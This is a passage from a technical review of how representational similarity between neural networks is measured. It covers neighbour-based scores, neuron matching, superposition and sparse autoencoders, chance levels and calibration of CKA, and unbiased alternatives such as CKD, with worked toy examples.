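With $k = 2$, the overlap between A and B rises from 0 to 1, because both models list the same two neighbours for every input, in opposite order. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that the score always reaches 1 as $k$ approaches the full set. Shuffling one model's inputs leaves an average overlap of $k/(n-1)$, which is 1/3 for $n = 4$ inputs and $k = 1$, and about 0.01 for $n = 1,024$ and $k = 10$. Huh and colleagues used this second pair of values for much of their evidence for convergence, with captioned images from Wikipedia. The same $k$ is a far more demanding test on a larger set, because ten neighbours make up the nearest 1% of 1,024 inputs but only the nearest 0.001% of a million.

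Cycle-kNN is one of two related scores that also come from Huh and colleagues. It takes an input's $k$ nearest neighbours in one model, finds the neighbours of each in the other model, and counts the input if it appears among them. Cycle-kNN can be much higher than neighbour overlap, because an input counts in full if just one of its $k$ neighbours leads back to it. A pair of models could have a cycle-kNN of 1 and an overlap of 0.1. Gröger, Wen and Brbić nevertheless call cycle-kNN stricter than neighbour overlap, because the relation has to hold in both directions.

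CKNNA (centered kernel nearest-neighbour alignment), from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), is a version of CKA that keeps the centred dot product between inputs $i$ and $j$ only if $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of $i$ in both models. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) applies the same restriction to the denominator, so the score is undefined when no pair meets it.

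| Score on the four inputs | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cycle-kNN | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| CKNNA | no shared neighbours | −1 | 0.16 |

At $k = 2$, neighbour overlap is at its maximum and CKNNA is at its minimum. Both models choose inputs 2 and 3 as the neighbours of input 1, but input 1's dot products with them are 3 and −3 in A, and −3 and 3 in B. CKNNA is higher at $k = 3$ because it also includes the opposite corner, where the models agree. CKA is higher still, at 0.47, because it includes each input's dot product with itself. Real data are rarely this extreme, but the example shows that CKNNA still depends on the size of the similarities, which neighbour overlap discards.

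The choice of $k$ has less effect on a comparison of many models. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) reports that CKNNA rises steadily with $k$ while the ordering of the models hardly changes. Huh and colleagues found that the upward trend in agreement between language and vision models was more pronounced at small $k$. These results are compatible because Huh and colleagues subtracted the smallest model's score and divided by the standard deviation, which removes the overall level of the scores.

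### Separating scale from geometry

Neighbour overlap, unlike CKA, covers only nearby inputs and ignores distances. If the two scores disagree about a pair of models, either difference could be responsible. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and proposes a score that ignores distances but covers all the inputs.

They start with all inputs unconnected and go through the pairs from nearest to farthest, adding a link whenever it joins two groups that had no connection. The result is a minimum spanning tree, with $n-1$ links. The score is the share of links that the two models' trees have in common:

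$$S_{H_0} = \frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{n-1}$$

You et al. call it $H_0$ skeleton overlap, after the branch of topology that studies how separate groups merge as a distance threshold rises. In the example, A's tree contains 1–2, 3–4 and one of A's two links of length 4, and B's tree contains 1–3, 2–4 and one of B's links of length 4. However one breaks the ties, the trees share two of their three links, so the score is 2/3, compared with an average of 1/2 after shuffling.

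You and colleagues show why the tree is global with an example of two tight clusters separated by a wide gap. If each cluster has more than $k$ members, all the neighbour lists stay inside the clusters, but the tree must cross the gap, which it does with a single link. When no distances tie, the tree also contains the link from every input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up more than half of the tree. Skeleton overlap is therefore more closely related to neighbour overlap than the contrast between local and global suggests. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968.

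The distance-aware variants of both scores keep the same shared neighbours or links but give each one a weight:

$$w_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde D_A(i,j) - \log \tilde D_B(i,j)|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\tilde D$ is the distance divided by the 90th percentile of all distances in that model. A link twice as long in one model as in the other gets a weight of 1/2 at $\tau = 1$ and about 0.001 at $\tau = 0.1$. Both shared links in the example differ by this factor, so skeleton overlap falls from 2/3 to 1/3 at $\tau = 1$. At $\tau = 0.01$, a 1% mismatch reduces a link's weight by 63%. Low scores are therefore unsurprising at small $\tau$, so You and colleagues look instead at whether scores still rise with model size, and find that this rise weakens as $\tau$ shrinks.

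Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, keep the distances and vary only the scale. Their neighbourhood-weighted RSA ranks all pairs of inputs by distance in each model, as Spearman RSA does, and then computes a weighted correlation:

$$\text{NW-RSA} = \frac{\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,\tilde u_{ij}\,\tilde v_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,\tilde u_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,\tilde v_{ij}^2}}$$

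where $\tilde u_{ij}$ and $\tilde v_{ij}$ are the pair's ranks in A and B minus their weighted means. With binary weights, a pair counts if either input is among the other's $k$ nearest in either model. Graded weights shrink smoothly with distance, $W_{ij} = \sqrt{e^{-D^A_{ij}/\tau}\,e^{-D^B_{ij}/\tau}}$. When every pair counts equally, the score is ordinary RSA.

Wu and Khosla built two toy cases from 20 points in five classes. When they moved the classes around but kept the arrangement inside each class, the score was 1.00 for $k$ up to 3, while ordinary RSA was 0.14. When they kept the classes in place and shuffled the points inside them, the score was −0.16 at $k = 1$, while ordinary RSA was 0.93. So the score can rise or fall as the neighbourhood widens. In 16 trained language models it rose, because agreement was weak on nearby sentences and much stronger overall.

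Binary weights tend to lower the score because they keep any pair that is close in *either* model. In the four-point example, $k = 1$ keeps the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 1–3 and 2–4. The ranks of these pairs are exactly reversed between the models, so the score is −1, against 0.5 for all pairs. If two models are unrelated and $k$ is small, about half the retained pairs have very low ranks in A and arbitrary ranks in B, and the other half the reverse, which gives a correlation near −0.6 instead of 0. Graded weights avoid the problem because they multiply one factor per model, which leaves unrelated ranks uncorrelated. Wu and Khosla got the same pattern with both kinds of weight, so the problem doesn't overturn their finding, but it makes binary scores at different $k$ hard to compare.

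### Matching neurons

All the neighbour scores ignore rotation, so they can't show whether individual neurons in two models correspond. One can test this by correlating the activations of every neuron in A with those of every neuron in B across the inputs, then either taking the most correlated partner for each neuron or finding the best one-to-one assignment. In the example, the first neurons of A and B have a correlation of 1, as do the second neurons. Rotating A by 45 degrees lowers the average correlation under the best assignment to 0.67 but doesn't change Procrustes similarity, CKA or neighbour overlap.

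This sensitivity is useful where the axes have meaning, as they do just after a nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately. It is harder to justify in the residual stream, which one can rotate without affecting the output.

One-to-one assignment requires layers of equal width. Soft matching, which Khosla and Williams introduced in 2024, removes the restriction by letting a neuron divide its weight among several partners:

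$$S_{\text{soft}} = \max_{P \ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\text{corr}(a_i, b_j), \qquad \sum_j P_{ij} = \frac{1}{N_A},\quad \sum_i P_{ij} = \frac{1}{N_B}$$

With two neurons in A and three in B, each A neuron distributes a weight of 1/2 and each B neuron receives 1/3. When A and B have the same number of neurons, the best solution is again a one-to-one assignment.

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, used 35 vision models to test how well four similarity scores separate model families. They measured the gap between within-family and between-family similarity in units of the typical spread of those similarities. The gap was 3.95 for RSA, 3.59 for soft matching, 3.03 for Procrustes and 2.02 for linear predictivity. The ranking depends on the assumption that models of the same family should be more alike, and they acknowledge that models from different families sometimes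 converge.

### Superposition

Matching neurons makes little sense if networks don't store information in individual neurons. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as the presence of a cat) than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that involves several neurons. This works if only a few features are active at once. Two networks could then have the same features but spread them across their neurons differently.

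Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, work out how much superposition lowers neuron-matching scores when both networks represent the same features. Suppose each neuron in A responds to one feature and each neuron in B mixes three features equally. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best possible correlation is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, and with $n$ features per neuron it is $1/\sqrt{n}$. If both networks mix features in pairs, but one groups them as (1,2), (3,4) and the other as (2,3), (4,5), each best match has a correlation of only 0.5.

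To separate features that are mixed together in a network's activations, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list called a dictionary. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active entries. Researchers hope each entry, also called a latent, will represent one feature.

Longon and colleagues trained pairs of toy networks that had to store 64 known features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Almost no neuron correlated above 0.5 with any neuron in the other network in how it treated the shared features. Replacing neurons with autoencoder latents raised soft matching scores sharply at 16 and 32 neurons but lowered them at 8, perhaps because the two 8-neuron networks had few features in common. In image classifiers trained from different seeds, the replacement raised scores in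 both tested layers of a vision transformer and in a deep layer of a ResNet, but lowered them in a middle layer of the ResNet. The true features of real networks aren't known, so the team couldn't rule out that the autoencoders had created some of the extra agreement.

Rotation-invariant scores are not immune. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, write the activations as $y = Az$, where $z$ lists the features and $A$ compresses them into fewer neurons. With many inputs and uncorrelated features of equal variance, linear CKA between two such networks approaches

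$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{\langle G_A, G_B\rangle}{\|G_A\|\,\|G_B\|}, \qquad G_A = A_A^\top A_A,\quad G_B = A_B^\top A_B$$

The formula depends only on how each network compresses the features, not on the features themselves. RSA on dot products has the same limit. If both networks compress $n$ features into $m$ neurons at random and independently, the expected value is about $m/(m+n)$. For two networks with the same 1,000 features in 100 neurons, that is about 0.09. If only about ten features are active at a time, compressed sensing (a theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements) suggests that on the order of 100 neurons can be enough to recover all the features.

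The scores can also rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. In simulations, Liu and colleagues found that some pairs with partly different features scored higher than pairs with identical features, because the networks with identical features compressed them more heavily. However, independent random compression is the worst case, and networks trained on similar data may well compress their features similarly.

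Their check on real vision models, DINO and CLIP, is weaker evidence than the theory. For most pairs and layers, one model's latents predicted the other's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. But the team trained the autoencoders jointly, with a loss that rewarded reconstructing each model from the other's latents, so some of the gain follows from the training. They suggest that superposition affects neighbour scores less, since compression tends to preserve local neighbourhoods, but leave the proof to future work.

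### Pairing features from separate dictionaries

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models. They ran the same text through two models, each with its own autoencoder, and paired every feature in one with the feature in the other whose activations correlated with it most strongly across tokens. This requires both models to split text into the same tokens. They then discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose features had no keyword in common among the five tokens that activated each most strongly, and cases where several features had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

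They then computed SVCCA and RSA on matrices in which each row represented a feature instead of the usual input, and held that feature's direction in its model's activation space. The scores therefore measure whether the features are arranged the same way relative to each other in both models, such as whether "king" is as far from "queen" in one model as in the other.

Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings of the same features. RSA was 0.195, against 0.0004. The pairing clearly matters, but the scores describe only the fifth of the features that remained after filtering, and Lan and colleagues say that removing the punctuation pairs raised the scores considerably. SVCCA would also be expected to exceed RSA in this way if a linear map can align the two arrangements of features but the distances within them differ. Results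 for small groups of features need particular care because random pairings can score higher. Between two small Pythia models, 24 features for emotions scored 0.83, but random pairings of them scored 0.15, three times the random score for 228 features about time.

Mismatches can also come from the dictionaries. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose showing that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random seeds learn mostly different latents. One dictionary may have a single entry for dogs where another has an entry for each breed. A feature with no match in another model might therefore have no match in a second dictionary for its own model. A fair test would match two dictionaries trained on the same model and use that score as the ceiling for scores between models.

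### One dictionary for several models

Training a single dictionary on both models avoids the matching step. A crosscoder does this, usually for a model before and after fine-tuning. Each feature has one activation but two directions, one for reconstructing each model. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, sort the features by

$$\rho = \frac{\|w_{\text{tuned}}\|}{\|w_{\text{base}}\| + \|w_{\text{tuned}}\|}$$

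and by the angle between the two directions. A value of $\rho$ near 0 or 1 marks a feature that only one model uses. Near 0.5 both models use it, and a large angle means that fine-tuning has turned it. The pressure to keep few features active can produce features that falsely appear to belong to one model, as Sinha and colleagues note from earlier work. To counter this, they force 6% of the features to be shared.

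Ognev and colleagues extended the approach to four unrelated language models of about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. Their method, SharedSAE, gives each model its own encoder and decoder around a shared dictionary of latents, and aligns stretches of text so that the models don't need the same tokenizer. Half of the training steps select the active latents using all the models jointly, and the other half use one randomly chosen model, so that the dictionary can later be used with a single model.

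The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations on average, compared with 83.1% for a separate autoencoder for each model. Its latents correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as those of separate autoencoders matched afterwards. A crosscoder trained on the same four models explained 57.4% of the variance.

The training loss rewards latents from one model for reconstructing the others, so it selects for whatever the models have in common and for encoders that extract it. These correlations therefore don't measure how similar the four models were to begin with, and Ognev and colleagues accordingly claim only that a shared dictionary can be learned for the models they tested.

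## What can be proved about chance levels, bias and meaning

Linear CKA ranges from 0 to 1, but two models with nothing in common still score above 0. Their score depends on the number of inputs and the width of the models, and simple algebra gives its approximate value.

### The chance level of CKA

Take two activation matrices $X$ and $Y$, each with $n$ inputs and $d$ neurons, and fill both with independent draws from a standard normal distribution. With centred columns, linear CKA is

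$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|^2}{\|X^\top X\|\,\|Y^\top Y\|}$$

Centring leaves $n-1$ free values in each column, so each entry of $X^\top Y$ is in effect a sum of $n-1$ products of unrelated numbers. These sums average zero, but their squares average $n-1$. The numerator of CKA adds up the squares of all $d^2$ entries, so it averages $(n-1)d^2$.

In $X^\top X$, each of the $d$ diagonal entries is a sum of $n-1$ squares, and the square of such a sum averages $(n-1)(n+1)$. The other $d(d-1)$ entries behave like those of $X^\top Y$. Together they average $(n-1)\,d\,(n+d)$, and the same holds for $Y^\top Y$. Dividing one average by the other, which is accurate for large matrices, gives

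$$\text{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{(n-1)\,d^2}{(n-1)\,d\,(n+d)} = \frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 0.33 at a width of 512 and 0.80 at a width of 4,096.

This agreement comes from the diagonal of each model's table of dot products between inputs. Each diagonal entry is an input's dot product with itself, which is about $d$ in both models, whatever they have learned. Dot products between different inputs are only about $\sqrt d$ in size and have random signs, so the diagonal makes up a larger share of the total as the models get wider. Spearman RSA leaves out the diagonal, and its chance level stays near zero at every width.

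*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, proves the result for the numerator without assuming normal distributions and gives the chance level as order $d/n$, which the formula reduces to for narrow models. It finds different patterns for the CCA family. Mean CCA between unrelated matrices peaks where the width roughly equals the number of inputs, PWCCA climbs towards its ceiling beyond that point, and SVCCA hardly changes with width because it keeps only a few directions.

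A width of 4,096 doesn't guarantee a chance level of 0.80, because the neurons of a real layer are correlated. Repeating the calculation for correlated normal activations replaces $d$ with the participation ratio, a measure of how many directions share the variance:

$$\gamma = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component. If a few directions dominate a layer and $\gamma$ is 50, the chance level with 1,024 inputs is about 0.05, however wide the layer is. Width still matters in practice. Within two families of vision models whose members differ only in width, Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that the score needed to exceed chance rose with the combined width of the pair, with a correlation of 0.88.

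The chance level of neighbour overlap is $k/(n-1)$ at any width, or about 0.01 for $k = 10$ and 1,024 inputs, because two unrelated models' lists of neighbours are random choices of $k$ inputs from the same $n-1$.

Width also inflates CKA when the models do share something. Gröger, Wen and Brbić consider two models whose neurons mix a common signal with private noise, and prove that at a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, no matter how weak the common signal is. The averages for their construction can be worked out as before. If $b$ is the chance level and $c$ is the CKA that unlimited inputs would give, then

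$$\text{CKA}_{\text{measured}} \approx b + (1-b)\,c$$

With 1,024 inputs, a true value of 0.25 produces a measured value of 0.50 at a width of 512 and 0.85 at a width of 4,096. A plot of these raw scores against model size would appear to show convergence, even though the true value is the same at both widths.

### Picking the best pair of layers

Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compute the score for every pair and report the highest. The highest of many chance scores exceeds the average chance score, and the gap grows with the number of pairs. If the models have $L_A$ and $L_B$ layers, there are $M = L_A L_B$ pairs. Let $\mu$ be the average chance score and $\sigma$ a measure of its spread. Gröger, Wen and Brbić prove that

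$$\mathbb{E}[\text{highest score}] \le \mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for a constant $C$, which can be 3.

The proof assumes that a single pair exceeds $\mu$ by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$. The probability that at least one of $M$ pairs does so is then at most $Me^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$, whether or not the pairs are independent. This bound is at least 1, and so uninformative, until $t$ reaches $\sigma\sqrt{2\log M}$. After that it falls so fast that larger values of $t$ add little to the average of the maximum over the $M$ pairs.

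A sharper form of the limit, from the same proof, rises only from about 3.5$\sigma$ above the mean for two 12-layer models (144 layer pairs) to about 4.4$\sigma$ for two 80-layer models (6,400 pairs). The actual inflation is usually smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, so searching them is like searching fewer pairs. The theorem is also little help in estimating the size of the effect unless $\sigma$ is known. For a score between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is guaranteed only to be at most 0.5, and with that value the limit exceeds 1, the highest possible score.

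Depth and width act together, because width sets the chance level for each pair of layers and deeper models are usually wider. Gröger, Wen and Brbić isolated the effect of depth with two artificial models whose layers were filled with independent random numbers, where each layer's width was eight times the number of inputs. The highest CKA across pairs of layers was consistently larger with 128 layers per model than with 2.

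### Calibration by shuffling

Shuffling estimates the chance level without any formula. If one reorders the inputs of model B but not those of model A, each row of A's matrix faces a row for some other input. Any real correspondence disappears, but the widths, the variances and the correlations between neurons all stay the same. Gröger, Wen and Brbić turn this into a calibrated score as follows:

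1. Choose a false-positive rate, usually 5%, and a number of shuffles $K$, such as 200.
2. Compute the score for every pair of layers and record the highest, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
3. Draw a random order of the inputs, apply it to every layer of model B, recompute the whole layer-by-layer matrix and record its highest score. Repeat this $K$ times.
4. Sort the $K$ shuffled results together with $T_{\text{obs}}$ and read off the threshold $\tau$, which is the 191st smallest of the 201 values at these settings.
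5. Rescale the observed score, setting negative results to zero:

$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T_{\text{obs}} - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

The procedure also yields a p-value, $(1+b)/(K+1)$, where $b$ is the number of shuffled results at or above $T_{\text{obs}}$. With 200 shuffles it can't fall below 1/201, or about 0.005. Anyone comparing many pairs of models still has to correct the p-values for the number of comparisons.

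Step 3 uses the same order for all layers because the shuffled data must resemble two real but unrelated models. Suppose all 32 layers of model B were identical. Searching them would be the same as searching one layer, and a shared shuffle preserves that. If each layer were shuffled separately, the test would take the highest score from 32 different sets of chance scores, which would set the threshold too high and miss real similarity. The formal guarantee on false positives also requires a shared order, since it depends on the observed and shuffled results being interchangeable when the models are unrelated.

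Taking the highest score before calibrating also matters. In the experiment with random layers, calibrating each pair separately and then picking the highest score still inflated the result as the number of layers grew, because more pairs made it more likely that one would cross the threshold by chance.

Suppose the best pair of layers in two wide models scores 0.85 and the threshold is 0.81. The calibrated score is then 0.04/0.19, or 0.21. Two narrower models with a raw score of 0.45 and a threshold of 0.30 also get 0.21. The rescaling is the relation above between measured and true CKA, solved for $c$, with the threshold in place of the average chance level. Because the threshold lies above that average, the calibrated score slightly underestimates $c$. Weak but real similarity can come out as exactly zero, so a score of zero means only that the data can't distinguish the models from unrelated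 ones.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić tested the method on unrelated random matrices with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 neurons, using normal distributions and others with more extreme values. Raw scores rose with width, while calibrated scores stayed at zero. The false positive rate never exceeded the intended 5%. When they added a shared signal, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength, so the method hadn't avoided false positives simply by rejecting everything. On trained vision and language models, calibration removed most of the apparent rise in CKA with model size but barely changed the rise in neighbour overlap.

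The computation is fast for scores that use tables of pairwise similarities, because one builds each table once and only relabels its rows and columns for each shuffle. With 200 shuffles, CKA took an extra 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old graphics card. Procrustes distance and CCA need a new matrix decomposition for every shuffle.

A more serious restriction is that the inputs must be interchangeable. In a data set with ten sentences from each of a hundred documents, sentences from the same document have similar representations in both models, so shuffling all thousand sentences freely treats them as more independent than they are. Shuffling in a way that preserves the grouping, for example by moving whole documents, avoids this problem.

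### Removing the bias by algebra

Since CKA's chance level comes from comparing each input with itself, one can leave those comparisons out. Song and colleagues derived the necessary correction in 2012 for HSIC, the quantity in CKA's numerator. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the two uncentred tables of dot products with their diagonals set to zero, and let $\mathbf{1}$ be a column of ones. The unbiased estimate is

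$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\langle \tilde K, \tilde L\rangle + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde K\mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde L\mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf{1}\right]$$

The last two terms provide the centring without reintroducing the diagonal. Debiased CKA uses this estimate in the numerator and in both factors of the denominator.

For models A and B in the four-input example, the bracket is 28 + 66.7 − 100 = −5.3 for A with B, and 172 + 66.7 − 100 = 138.7 for each model with itself. Debiased CKA is therefore −0.04, whereas ordinary CKA was 0.47. Shuffling the four inputs through all 24 orders gives an average ordinary CKA of 0.49, so this test also puts the observed 0.47 slightly below chance.

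Debiased CKA and calibrated CKA agreed closely in the tests by Gröger, Wen and Brbić. Debiasing is algebraic and needs no shuffles, but it applies only to CKA and doesn't correct for having picked the best of many layers.

A second bias arises when the neurons themselves are a sample. Neuroscientists record hundreds of neurons from regions that contain far more, and they want the similarity of the regions, not of the recordings. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA is then too low on average. For samples of $N_A$ and $N_B$ neurons, they derive the approximation

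$$\mathbb{E}[\text{estimate}] \approx \frac{\text{CKA}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\gamma_A-1}{N_A}\right)\left(1+\frac{\gamma_B-1}{N_B}\right)}}$$

where $\gamma_A$ and $\gamma_B$ are the participation ratios of the full populations. If both populations have a participation ratio of 300 and one records 200 neurons from each, two perfectly aligned populations score about 0.40. The denominator causes the problem. It compares each population with itself, so each sampled neuron meets itself, just as each input did before. Chun and colleagues leave out those comparisons as well, and in simulations with a known answer of 1 their estimator recovered it even from few neurons. They acknowledge that some bias remains, because CKA takes a square root and divides.

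Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, trace the same underestimate, in both CCA and CKA, to errors in individual directions. With few neurons, the sample's principal components point away from the population's, and the low-variance components become almost random mixtures. To compensate, Kang and colleagues assume that the population's variances fall off as a power law, estimate how fast, and calculate how much the sampling has blurred each direction. Only the first few directions can be recovered, and the result depends on the power-law assumption being correct.

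### An unbiased alternative to CKA

Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no correction can remove the bias of CKA entirely when neurons are sampled. Their argument needs only two response patterns, $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$, which are uncorrelated across inputs. Every neuron in population A follows $\varphi_1$. In population B, a share $p$ of the neurons follows $\varphi_1$ and the rest follow $\varphi_2$. The true CKA is

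$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{p^2 + (1-p)^2}}$$

If one records $N$ neurons from B, only the number that follow $\varphi_1$ gives information about $p$, and the probability of each possible count is a polynomial in $p$. Any estimator's expected value is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so it is also a polynomial in $p$. The true CKA isn't, so the two can't agree over any range of $p$, and CKA has no unbiased estimator. Neither does the squared Procrustes distance, which in this example is $2 - 2\sqrt p$ and so isn't a polynomial either.

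The centered kernel distance (CKD) combines the ingredients of CKA by adding and subtracting instead of dividing:

$$\text{CKD}^2 = \langle \bar K,\bar K\rangle + \langle \bar L,\bar L\rangle - 2\langle \bar K,\bar L\rangle$$

Here $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ are the centred tables, each divided by its number of neurons, and the brackets average over pairs of inputs. For the two populations, the squared distance is $2(1-p)^2$, which is a polynomial. Xiong and colleagues construct an unbiased estimator for the general case by leaving out every comparison of an input or a neuron with itself.

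They also prove how quickly its error shrinks. With $n$ inputs and samples of $N_A$ and $N_B$ neurons,

$$\text{Var} \le C\left[\text{CKD}^2\,\epsilon + \epsilon^2\right],\qquad \epsilon = \frac1n+\frac1{N_A}+\frac1{N_B}$$

The variance therefore shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon$ when the representations differ, and to $\epsilon^2$ when they are identical. The rate doesn't depend on how many dimensions the inputs vary in, so natural images don't necessarily require vastly more samples than simple patterns. We can also use the theorem to decide whether to sample more inputs or more neurons. With 1,000 inputs and 100 neurons from each population, $\epsilon$ is 0.021. Ten times as many inputs would reduce it only to 0.0201, while ten times as many neurons would reduce it to 0.003.

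The constant $C$ could be very large for language models, because it grows with the fourth power of the activations' distance from their mean and a residual stream may have a few extreme coordinates. Unlike CKA, CKD changes when one model's activations are scaled up. Xiong and colleagues claim only that CKD's errors are easier to predict, not that it is a better measure.

Xiong and colleagues object to baselines such as shuffling because an empirical zero point doesn't correct the bias from sampling inputs and neurons. This is fair if the goal is to estimate a quantity for a whole population, but a calibrated score measures how far a result exceeds chance, and Gröger, Wen and Brbić agree that similarity has no true scale to recover. The CKD estimator also can't replace shuffling for neighbour overlap or for the highest score among a thousand layer pairs. Xiong and colleagues suggest a permutation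 test of their own when CKD is close to zero, where their usual method of estimating the error breaks down. Their null hypothesis is that the representations are identical, whereas Gröger, Wen and Brbić's is that they are unrelated.

The two groups interpret the same value on random data in opposite ways. Xiong and colleagues also consider two independent matrices of normally distributed random numbers, and for equal widths their formula for ordinary CKA reduces to $d/(n+d)$, the chance level derived above. With 1,024 inputs and 512 neurons, this gives 0.33. Gröger, Wen and Brbić treat this value as inflated from 0, because the matrices are unrelated, whereas Xiong and colleagues treat it as reduced from 1, because they regard the neurons as samples from an infinite population. With infinitely many random neurons, each input would resemble only itself in both models, so the models' similarity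 patterns would match.

For a language model, the first reading is usually the natural one, because researchers can record every neuron in a layer. For the same reason, the impossibility proof, which relies on sampling neurons, doesn't directly apply. In this setting, correcting for sampled neurons can mislead. When Gröger, Wen and Brbić gave two artificial models a shared signal, a version of Chun and colleagues' estimator stayed near its maximum at every width, far above both debiased and calibrated CKA.

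### Similarity that comes from the inputs

None of these corrections removes the similarity between two networks that comes from their inputs. Two photographs of the same beach have similar pixels, so even an untrained network tends to give them similar representations. Shuffling doesn't help, because it breaks the match between the two networks' representations of each photograph, so the shuffled baseline doesn't include this similarity.

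A simple case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each input is a list of $p$ independent random numbers, and each network is a single linear layer with $d$ neurons and its own random weights. With unlimited inputs, the CKA between the networks depends only on their weights. It is about $d/(p+d)$, by the same calculation as for the chance level but with $p$ in place of $n$. For 100-dimensional inputs and 1,000 neurons, this is 0.91. With 1,024 inputs, the chance level from shuffling would be only about 0.08, so two untrained networks would get a calibrated score of about 0.9.

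Gröger, Wen and Brbić ran the same random inputs through unrelated random networks, and their calibrated CKA stayed at zero. According to the formula, linear networks can give this result only if the inputs vary in many more dimensions than the networks have neurons. Natural images and sentences often have strong groupings, so the test gives little evidence about how calibrated CKA behaves on them.

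In 2022, Cui and colleagues proposed a correction for RSA and CKA, which Gröger, Wen and Brbić describe as a regression that removes the effects of shared input statistics. In outline, one predicts each model's table of similarities from the similarities between the raw inputs and compares what is left over. The result depends on how one measures the similarity of raw inputs. Pixels are an obvious choice for images, but sentences have no equally obvious measure, since one can compare their words, length or syntax. The correction can also remove too much, since a trained network may preserve some similarities between inputs because they are useful.

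### CKA as agreement between decoders

Even an unbiased score of 0.6 has no obvious meaning by itself. In 2024, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams interpreted such scores in terms of what a linear decoder can extract from the activations. According to Xiong and colleagues' summary, CKD equals the average distance, over random tasks, between the signals decoded from the two models.

The algebra takes a few lines. Give every input a random target value and collect the values in a vector $z$. A simple decoder weights each neuron by how strongly it varies with the target, so its weights are $X^\top z$. Its outputs for all the inputs are then $XX^\top z = Kz$, and for the other model they are $Lz$. If the target values are independent with variance one, averaging over all such tasks gives

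$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Kz)\cdot(Lz)\big] = \langle K, L\rangle, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|Kz - Lz\|^2 = \|K-L\|^2$$

The first quantity is the numerator of CKA, which divides it by the typical size of each model's outputs. The second is the squared CKD, apart from scale.

In the four-input example, suppose the task is to separate inputs 1 and 2 (target 1) from inputs 3 and 4 (target −1). Model A's decoder outputs 16 times the target, and model B's outputs 4 times the target. For the task of separating inputs 1 and 3 from 2 and 4, the factors are 4 for model A and 16 for model B. Both models can solve both tasks, but the strength of the simple decoder's output on each task differs between them, and CKA is sensitive to that difference.

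An ordinary least-squares decoder would rescale its weights and solve both tasks perfectly in both models. Averaging the agreement between least-squares decoders over random tasks gives the sum of the squared canonical correlations. Choosing between CKA and CCA is therefore partly a choice of decoder. CKA corresponds to a decoder that relies on high-variance directions, as heavily regularised regression does, while CCA corresponds to one that can use any direction equally.

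The interpretation covers only the average over random tasks, most of which assign arbitrary values to the inputs. A researcher usually cares about one property, such as sentiment or the language of a text, and two models can agree on average but differ on it. This fits the BERT test by Ding and colleagues, where a sentiment probe had deteriorated badly by the time CKA detected a change. The decoders are also linear and, like probes, show only what can be read from the representations, not what either model uses.

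## Tests in which the right answer is known

An unbiased score can still measure the wrong thing. To test a score, researchers assemble a set of representations, decide in advance which ones should count as similar, and check whether the score ranks those as more similar than the others. They may base the decision on how they built the models, for example by counting two networks as similar if they differ only in their random starting weights. They may also base it on what the models do, for example by counting two networks as different if one classifies sentences much better than the other. Both approaches rely on the researchers' own idea of similarity, and a score that does well under one idea can do badly under another.

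### Matching layers between copies of a network

When Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA in 2019, they also proposed a test for it. The test uses two networks of the same design, trained from different random seeds. For each layer of one network, the layer of the other with the highest similarity score should be the one at the same position.

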